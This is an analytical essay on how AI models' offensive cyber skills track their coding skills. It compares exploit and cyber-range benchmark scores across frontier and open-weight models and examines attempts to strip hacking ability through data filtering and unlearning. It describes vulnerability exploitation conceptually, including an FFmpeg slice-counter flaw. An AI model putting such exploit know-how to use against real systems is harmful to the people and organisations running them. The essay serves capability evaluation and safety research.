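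The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts and found a somewhat slower rate for hacking, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. The difference between these figures is probably not meaningful. UK AISI's estimates for the longest tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it capped how much text a model could process to keep results comparable over time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend and reached the limit of what the test could measure.

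Models reached high scores on coding and hacking benchmarks at about the same time, although *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that the best models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench only around December. By June, Epoch AI considered that Mythos Preview, released in April, had essentially saturated Cybench, and CAISI measured the same model at 89.6% on SWE-bench.

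We would expect similar growth rates if coding and hacking were the same skill, but also if they were separate skills that both benefited from larger models and better training.

### Newer models on harder tests

Scores from mid-2026 are more useful for telling these possibilities apart, because the best models' scores are more spread out on the hard tests. They appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI tested coding on SWE-bench and on PortBench, which asks models to rewrite a program in a different programming language. PortBench is private, so developers can't train for it directly. The hacking tests were ExploitBench, the ladder of V8 exploits, and CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles.

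| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench | SWE-bench Verified | OTIS-AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 | 89.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 | 87.1 | 97.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 75.3 | 98.6 |

Maths scores are no longer useful for prediction here, because all four models get nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 seems fairly close to the others on SWE-bench, but it scores about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench, which is a private test, and rather less than half as much on ExploitBench. The PortBench result suggests that GLM-5.2 was well behind in both coding and hacking. Comparing only SWE-bench with ExploitBench would give the false impression that it had learned to code without learning to hack.

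The four models also rank in the same order on PortBench as on ExploitBench, but the sizes of the gaps differ. GPT-5.5's score for rewriting programs is within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's, but its score for building exploits is 16.5 points lower. This is some evidence that exploit development can vary independently of coding among the strongest models. GPT-5.5 also scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag puzzles, which suggests that hacking involves more than one skill.

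Lee and Brumley found a similar division within ExploitBench. Several models, including earlier versions of Kimi and GLM, usually triggered a bug but failed to gain control inside V8's sandbox, a step that no longer resembles ordinary debugging. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained that control but tended not to escape the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview regularly did.

### The case of Kimi K3

The strongest apparent exception to the shared rise is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes K3 as matching the top models on benchmarks. Moonshot AI says K3 can sustain long engineering sessions with little supervision, on work as demanding as compiler development. That ability should help with the ExploitBench vulnerabilities in V8's compiler.

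K3's hacking results were much weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best US models averaged 20. A score of 32% corresponds to about five of the 16 steps, the same number as in the two lowest tiers, which have clear counterparts in everyday programming. The score is an average over easy and hard vulnerabilities, so K3 may have completed more steps on some and fewer on others.

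UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. They estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models do so in six or seven.

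Refusals do not explain the gap, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models. They called the results preliminary because the way they had to host K3 limited which tests they could run.

The Decoder suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so its answers would give another model plenty of good programming to train on but very little exploit development. That model could then match Fable on ordinary benchmarks without acquiring Fable's hacking skill. If this is right, distillation unintentionally separated the two capabilities in K3, and the classifiers limited the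 hacking skill K3 acquired as well as protecting Anthropic's own service.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, so a large contribution would have had to come from earlier Claude models or from non-public access. K3 is also better at attacks than we would expect if the explanation were right. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 solved several self-contained problems involving memory corruption and browser exploitation, and was good at adapting public exploit techniques to new conditions. K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

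Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to missing security knowledge. Reliability here means keeping track of an attack, recovering from setbacks and finishing. K3's single complete run through The Last Ones fits that account. UK AISI is more cautious about inferring causes from such results. It notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a model could stall on a range because it lacks hacking skill or because it lacks the general ability to plan and carry out long tasks. K3 would be an exception to the shared rise only if the cause were a lack of hacking skill.

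A more ordinary possibility is that K3 was several months behind the best US models at everything, and that public coding tests did not show it. GLM-5.2 is the precedent. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a US model released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of one released about four months earlier, so by that measure it was no further behind on hacking than on other skills. A PortBench score for K3 would help settle the matter, but the joint evaluation covered only cyber skills.

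The size of the gap also depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another open-weight model, on the 21 ExploitBench vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution. MiMo scored 32.4% under the original set-up and 67.0% after the researchers changed how the test handled long runs, without any further training. GPT-5.5's reference score on the same tasks was 58.6%, but its runs were much shorter, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

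CAISI's version of ExploitBench already partly allows for models that give up early, so K3 might not gain as much as MiMo did. Better elicitation might also raise the US models' scores. Still, MiMo's scores doubled with no change to its weights, so K3's 32% should be read as its performance in one set-up, not the limit of its skill. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control which set-up an attacker uses.

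## Strong coding models that were not trained to hack

Outsiders know little about how Kimi K3 was trained, but Anthropic has said more about its Opus models. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, the company intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. If so, any offensive skill the two models have is a by-product of other training.

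This makes the Opus models something like a natural experiment. Neither was trained to hack, so the difference between their scores should show how much general improvement contributes on its own. Mythos 5 came out six weeks before Opus 5 and is about as good at coding, so comparing those two should show which hacking skills a strong coding model can still lack. If Mythos 5 was trained to hack, which is uncertain, the comparison would also show what that training adds.

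### What the tests ask for

Anthropic ran its attack tests with the misuse classifiers switched off.

Anthropic's in-house OSS-Fuzz test is named after a Google project that feeds open-source programs huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. The model gets one of about 830 entry points across 228 projects, where an entry point is a place the program takes in that input. Each program is fully patched, and the model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find one and exploit it as far as it can. A file that only crashed the photograph program would earn 0.2. Higher scores require more precise control over the program's memory, and the top score of 1.0 requires control over which instruction the program runs next. Any score above zero therefore means the model found a flaw, and a higher score means it got further in exploiting it.

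The Firefox 147 test gives the model crashes to exploit, so it doesn't have to find them itself. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, found the crashes in that version of the browser, and Mozilla fixed them in the next one. The model works on the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, without the sandbox that normally surrounds it, and has to copy a secret into another folder. Such code can't normally do that, so success requires arbitrary code execution. Each model makes five attempts at each of 50 crash categories, 250 in all. It earns half marks for controlling a register, a small slot where the processor holds a value it is working on.

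Anthropic ran each model ten times on each of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, the tiered benchmark of V8 exploits. In half of the runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw (% of targets) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz: top grade (number of targets) | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
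| Firefox 147: half marks or better (% of attempts) | 68.8 | 87.2 | 90.0 | at least 98.0 |
| Firefox 147: working exploit (% of attempts) | 8.8 | 52.4 | 88.4 | 98.0 |
| ExploitBench: arbitrary code execution (of 410 runs) | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |

### What general improvement brought

Opus 5 found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8. The difference in exploitation was much larger. Opus 5 produced 131 working Firefox exploits, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 full ExploitBench exploits, compared with two.

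Coding scores rose much less over the same upgrade. The table below uses Fable 5 in place of Mythos 5 because the two share weights. SWE-bench Pro is a harder version of SWE-bench Verified, with changes that span several files. DeepSWE has 113 long engineering tasks written from scratch. FrontierCode grades changes to real projects on their quality as well as on whether they work.

| Coding test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
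|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4 | 89.5 | 86.6 |
| DeepSWE | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| FrontierCode | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |

Fable's classifiers sometimes route ordinary engineering work to Opus 4.8, so Fable's scores may slightly understate what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 directly on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. After five rounds of work, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both passed 93% of the hidden tests, and Opus 4.8 passed 90%.

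Why would a gain of seven to ten points on most of these tests go with a fiftyfold increase in ExploitBench exploits? One possible reason is that an exploit is a chain. Suppose it takes ten steps, all of which must work, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of the others. Its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{10}$$

The model finishes 0.6% of the time when *p* is 0.60, 25% when it is 0.87, and 31% when it is 0.89. These rates are close to the shares of ExploitBench runs in which Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 achieved arbitrary code execution (0.5%, 24% and 32%). So a model that becomes steadily more reliable can look as though it has suddenly acquired a new skill. The arithmetic is only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty, and Lee and Brumley saw models stall at particular tiers.

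Opus 5 got past the two tiers that resemble everyday debugging. In the runs with reminders to keep trying, it averaged 10.1 of ExploitBench's 16 steps, while Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6, about the number of steps in those two tiers. Opus 5 also produced 99 complete exploits, so it can evidently gain control of another program's memory. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, Opus 5 learned to do this without practising it, which means a good coding model can keep making progress after an attacker's work stops resembling a programmer's.

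### Level at finding, behind at exploiting

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in almost the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets, but Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but not as strong at developing exploits.

In the Firefox tests, Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at gaining an initial foothold in the browser, but worse at turning that foothold into a working exploit. Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 218 attempts, compared with 225 for Mythos 5. Of its attempts that reached half marks, Opus 5 turned 60% into working exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

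The claim that the two models are equally good at finding flaws has weaker support. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 78% and 80%, although Mythos 5.1 was far better than Opus 5 at exploitation. When models of different strength score this close together, they have often reached the highest score the test allows. Anthropic picked entry points that already had a known crashing input, but the remaining fifth may be too hard to reach within the limits of a run. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found better vulnerability discovery in the November version, so the earlier models probably still had room to improve. Anthropic also treats the near-tie in partial Firefox results as evidence about finding flaws, but the Firefox test supplies the crashes, so it doesn't measure whether the models could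 have found them.

The evidence of a gap in exploitation also varies in strength. The numbers of top grades, four against 13, are so small that two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5, a much smaller gap than the later one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The Firefox test provides the best evidence, because the difference is large and each model made 250 attempts.

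ExploitGym, a test by university researchers with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, suggests that the gap between two models can depend on how much time they get. Anthropic's version has 869 real vulnerabilities: 502 in ordinary open-source software, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the bug and has to use it to run its own code and read a secret. A judge checks each success, because the model might have got in through some other flaw. Anthropic used each model as its own judge, which is not ideal. With two hours per vulnerability, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, but it fell behind when both had six hours, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5*. Mythos 5 apparently made better use of the extra four hours, perhaps because it knows more about exploitation or just because it is better at sticking with a hard problem.

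### Why finding came first

Earlier models showed the same split. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. On an earlier and larger version of OSS-Fuzz, with about 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the bottom two grades, and Opus 4.6 produced fewer than 300. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

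One of Mythos Preview's discoveries shows why skill at reading code helps so much in finding flaws. FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table can only hold numbers up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses the highest to mean "no slice". The separate counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535, because the count starts at zero. FFmpeg then treats an empty position next to the frame as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it set aside.

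The vulnerability dates from 2010, and every human reviewer and automated tool had missed it since. Noticing it takes the attention of a very good code reviewer and the patience to check what happens at slice 65,535. But Carlini and colleagues think the few stray bytes would be hard to turn into a working attack. In another case, Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

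Epoch AI saw the same pattern in public evidence. Its estimate of a seven-month lead for Mythos Preview (with a range of three to 13 months) came mostly from tests of exploitation. Strong models had already nearly maxed out its tests of finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch looked at what happened when companies used the model. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

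A few cases suggest that other models would also have found some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The security startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined its code, found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both advantages depend partly on the ability to build exploits, since a working exploit confirms that the flaw is real.

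So general coding ability seems to have led first to skill at finding vulnerabilities and some time later to skill at exploiting them. By July, it had given Opus 5 considerable skill at both.

### Attacks on whole networks

The evidence on network attacks is mixed. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 5, supplied by Anthropic, on three cyber ranges and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the institute's findings word for word. Kimi K3 completed the range called The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while Opus 5 completed the whole attack eight times in ten.

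Doing Life, a newer range of the same kind, adds some basic defenses, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July 2026. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt, one step further than any earlier model, but averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model that had finished it.

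Opus 5 looks weaker on CyScenarioBench. Irregular, which built the benchmark, based the scenarios on real incidents but wrote them from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have seen the answers. Each scenario is a chain of dependent stages in which the model has to choose between branches and recover from its own mistakes. The simulated networks have monitoring that responds to the intruder, and employees who vary in how careful they are. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, Opus 5 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

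Chance could explain some of the conflict. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so UK AISI could easily have missed a moderate difference between the models. The other test had only nine challenges, so a single challenge that Mythos 5 always solved and Opus 5 never solved would account for 11 of the 13 points between them. The set-up also affects the scores. In earlier results that Epoch AI collected, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench and Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, both well below the later figures.

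The tests also differ in that Irregular's networks react to an intruder, while UK AISI's ranges only record signs of the intrusion. UK AISI judged the three models similarly capable only of attacking small, weakly defended company networks that they were already inside. This part of an attack is the closest to system administration, so we would expect a good general-purpose agent to need the least special training for it. An attacker has to adapt more when the network responds, and Opus 5 may be worse at that than Mythos 5.

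The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees attack skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. The institute's evidence included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, after Mythos Preview. The two companies reached that point within a short time of each other, which fits the by-product explanation, but they could also have started training their models on security tasks at about the same time.

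### Where did Mythos get its skill?

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 measures what training in hacking adds only if Mythos 5 had such training. Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute that model's attacking skill to the same improvements that made it better at fixing vulnerabilities. If this is also true of Mythos 5, neither model had special training in hacking, and the gap must have another cause.

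Four days after the announcement, Beren Millidge doubted this in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), arguing that Mythos was probably the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. Millidge only suspected this and had no inside knowledge. The suspicion fits the Firefox results, because we would expect repeated practice on complete exploits to make a model good at finishing them.

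Anthropic has published too little to settle the matter. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Size alone could be the explanation. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 5, so the Mythos models may be larger or at least more expensive to run, and a larger model might be slightly more reliable at every step. In the ten-step example, raising *p* from 0.87 to 0.89 was enough to reproduce the ExploitBench gap, and a difference that small would barely show up on most coding tests. Reproducing the Firefox gap would take a somewhat larger increase, from about 0.94 to 0.99.

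Anthropic's two statements also differ in strength. It says it "intentionally avoided" training the Opus models on hacking tasks, but only that it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview to have hacking skills. The weaker wording would allow for some security exercises among many thousands of others. Neither statement covers the text the models learned from. For Opus 5, that text included public web pages and the output of other models. Public web pages include many explanations of exploits, and Anthropic doesn't say it took the more drastic step of removing them. The text from other models could also have passed on some skill, if any of those models were good at hacking. "Not trained to hack" therefore seems to mean only that Opus 5 was given no hacking exercises.

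Both statements suited Anthropic when it made them. Releasing an Opus model to the public with lighter restrictions is easier to defend if the model had no hacking practice. The claim that Mythos's skill emerged on its own supports the company's warning that other developers' models will soon have the same skill. This is no reason to think either statement is false, but outsiders cannot check them.

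The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 depends on only one of these statements being true, so it is more reliable. The comparison with Mythos 5 still shows that two models can write code about equally well and differ a lot in how often they finish an exploit. The reason for the difference matters mainly for predicting what the next model will be able to do. If Mythos 5's lead came from practice, a developer could withhold that practice and expect some of the gap to last. If it came from size or general reliability, later Opus models will close the gap even if no one intends it.

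There is some sign that the gap is closing. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 70%. They scored the test differently, but their results for Opus 4.8 were only about two points apart (38.1% and 40%), so the comparison is probably fair. If so, Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July with no hacking practice, was better at exploiting V8 than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. By September, though, Mythos 5.1 had moved further ahead, with more than twice as many full exploits as Opus 5.

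### Small models that trained only on code

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a cleaner experiment, testing the same models before and after hacking practice, though with much smaller open models. The team collected 6,188 write-ups in which contestants explain how they solved capture-the-flag puzzles. The original puzzles often can no longer be run, so the team had one copy of a language model play the contestant while another copy, which could consult the write-up, imitated the computer's replies. They kept only the sessions in which the contestant found the right hidden text, discarded the longest ones, and used the remaining 9,464 for training.

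The strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, solved 22.0% of 323 test puzzles before practice and 33.4% after. So practice added something that this model's general training had not.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had trained intensively to fix bugs in software projects. Before any security training, both did worse than general-purpose models of the same size.

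| Model (billions of parameters) | Puzzles solved before security training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (7) | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM (7) | 0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (32) | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM (32) | 12.7 | 26.3 |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging and code completion skills do not transfer to cybersecurity, which seems to contradict the Opus results. The data don't support so general a claim. The smaller coding model solved nothing because it could no longer follow instructions properly, which the team attributes to severe overfitting. A model in that state would probably fail at most tasks other than fixing bugs.

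The larger model's deficit comes almost entirely from one set of puzzles. On InterCode-CTF, a set of 91 puzzles for high-school students, it solved 31, while the general-purpose model solved 62. Only four of those puzzles involve exploiting a compiled program or a website. The rest mostly involve breaking codes, finding hidden data and taking programs apart. On the 192 university-level puzzles, which include 38 on exploiting compiled programs, the two models solved eight and nine. The baseline is also imperfect because SWE-agent-LM started from a coding version of Qwen2.5 and the study compares it with the general version, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone trained the model to fix bugs.

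After security training, the deficit almost vanished. The small models finished within 0.1 points of each other and the large ones within 1.6. Debugging had given the coding specialists no head start, but they could still learn security work.

The narrowly trained coding models in *CyberGym* and the later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* showed no special skill at hacking either. The Opus models learned to code as part of much broader training that also improved their reasoning, tool use and persistence on long tasks. Training a small model on bug fixes does little to improve these abilities. A model trained too narrowly to hack well may therefore also be a poor choice for most programming, much of which depends on the same abilities.

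## Taking attack knowledge out of a model

Anthropic only withheld hacking exercises from Opus 5. A developer can go further and remove some of a coding model's attack skill, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot published the model's exploit scores with and without the removal. Those scores are the most direct evidence so far of how much hacking skill a developer can remove from a strong coding model.

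### Three ways to remove a skill

The simplest method is to filter the training data. The developer uses a classifier to find and discard material about attacks, then trains the model on the rest. For the photograph program, a filter would discard an article on choosing the 16 bytes. It would probably keep the patch that added the length check and a lesson on how programs arrange memory, and a model could learn much of what the article teaches from those.

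Filters that remove whole documents also discard useful text, because unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, according to earlier work cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

A developer can also keep the attack material and use it to train the model to be worse at attacks. *DETER* (2026) does this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, using material that a filter would have removed. Teaching a model to refuse, by contrast, leaves the skill in place. Removing the skill is difficult because debugging and exploitation both depend on understanding memory, so a developer that eases off this training whenever coding scores fall will also preserve much of what an attacker needs.

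The third method, unlearning, edits a model after it has learned the skill. The developer picks a set of texts to forget and a set to retain, then changes the weights until the model does badly on the texts to forget and as well as before on the rest. Shared skills survive because the retained texts depend on them. Rathi and Radford read the earlier research as showing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model, which is the product of pretraining, has it. Further training can generally restore at least part of a removed skill, although filtering tends to withstand this better than unlearning.

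### What Moonshot AI filtered

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the training done after the base model. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The company put the model online on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can now download it.

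*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot AI's finding that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. (Mid-training comes between pretraining and the later practice on tasks, and usually uses more carefully chosen text than pretraining.) For the public release, the company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

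Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, because training on them improves a model's security skills whatever the developer intended. The unfiltered build had been trained on both text about attacks and related tasks, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

The filtering also started late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the launch, reports that Moonshot AI used the same base model as K3 and did no new pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore still had whatever that base model had learned about security from general text.

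### One sixth of the gain

Moonshot AI measured the effect on its own exploit test. The tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. For each task, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual defenses switched on.

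K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the unfiltered build of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, and the filtered build that the company released solved 81.0%. The share of the gain that filtering undid is

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

or about one sixth. The other five sixths came from training that was supposed to contain no security material.

That fraction probably understates the effect, because three attempts per task hide some of the difference between two strong models. Suppose all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent. A model that solves a share *s* of tasks within three attempts would then succeed on any single attempt with probability

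$$p = 1 - (1 - s)^{1/3}$$

This gives 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered build and 42% for the released one. On that scale, filtering removed about 12 points of a 42-point gain, or more than a quarter. This figure is only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty, but it would matter to an attacker who had a single chance.

The test also seems to be very small. Moonshot AI has not published it, so outsiders can't count the tasks. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a fourth score, 85.7% for the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (seven, 17, 18 and 19). If there are 21 tasks, filtering lowered the model's score by two tasks. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck. The rise from seven tasks to 17 is far too large to be luck, so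 the evidence that most of the skill survived is much stronger than the evidence that filtering removed any.

So much may have survived either because general coding practice taught the model to build exploits or because the filter missed a lot of security material. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data, which makes it hard to tell how thorough the filter was. If the filter missed a lot, hacking would look less separable from coding than it is.

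K3's earlier weakness is a reason to favor the first explanation. Irregular had attributed K3's remaining gap in attacks mainly to unreliability over long tasks, and K3.1 Pro is much more reliable. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026) reports results from Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions with AI agents. On its measure of how dependably a model runs commands, K3 was 4.5% below the average model and K3.1 Pro is 7.9% above it. Greater reliability would let K3.1 Pro finish more exploits even with no new security knowledge.

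### Coding scores and outside tests

K3.1 Pro's coding improved despite the filtering. The table combines Moonshot AI's own results with tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, which Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A dash means there is no published score.

| Test | Who ran it | K3 | K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | K3.1 Pro, released |
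|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit test (% solved in three attempts) | Moonshot AI | 33.3 | 90.5 | 81.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench, long coding tasks (%) | Moonshot AI | 55.95 | – | 61.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line (%) | Artificial Analysis | 13 | – | 67 |
| CyberGym, end-to-end version (%) | Artificial Analysis | 58 | – | 95 |
| Cyber Index (%) | Artificial Analysis | 41 | – | 64 |

The dashes limit what we can learn from the table about how much filtering harmed the model's programming ability. K3.1 Pro is a better programmer than K3, but it also had far more training, and the unfiltered build might have been better still. On ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* lists 31.5 for K3.1 Pro and 65.0 for a leading commercial model. This weak result would be consistent with harm from filtering, because security material often teaches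 how to take compiled programs apart, and the filter may have removed useful examples. However, K3.1 Pro also trails on difficult science and reasoning tests, so it may just be weaker in several areas.

The outside tests leave little doubt that the released model is good at security work. They can't measure the filter's effect, because Artificial Analysis had only the filtered model. It tested that model through Moonshot AI's own service before the weights were public. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a cyber test of the downloadable weights. UK AISI and CAISI had published a joint assessment of K3 in July.

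According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot AI said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, but it did not promise a harmless model. It also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that gets little attention. The company says the released model is less capable at attacks than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

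Filtering did change K3.1 Pro's rank among open models on the company's test. If the test has 21 tasks, the unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by one task, and the released model lost to it by one. But on the Cyber Index, the released model beats DeepSeek, 64% to 57%. Whether a developer has kept a promise to stay behind other models therefore depends on which test it uses.

### The attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's skill

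Anthropic had tried something similar six months earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the week after it announced Mythos Preview, it said it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the method, which could have involved filtering, penalties during training or both.

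Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. On *CyberGym*, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points, so the two models were level. Mowshowitz also judged their cyber skills similar in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

The reduction could still have worked even though the score stayed level, because Opus 4.7 might have improved without it. The previous upgrade raised the *CyberGym* score from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 67% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 3*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. (The later figure of 73.8% is also for Opus 4.6, so the two charts must have used different set-ups.) After a rise of 16 points, we would expect a better coding model to gain at least a few more. There was also room to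 improve, since Mythos Preview scored 83%.

But scores also stall or fall unintentionally. In the same upgrade, Opus 4.7 lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, though Anthropic had announced no plan to make the model worse at searching. Anthropic also published no score for an Opus 4.7 without the deliberate reduction, whereas Moonshot AI could compare two builds of one model.

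*CyberGym* is also poorly suited to detecting the effect, because it tests crash reproduction, which is so close to debugging that an AI developer would struggle to lower one skill without lowering the other. A reduction might be clearer in exploit development. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench results show that Opus 4.7 kept some specialised skill, but not how much it would otherwise have had.

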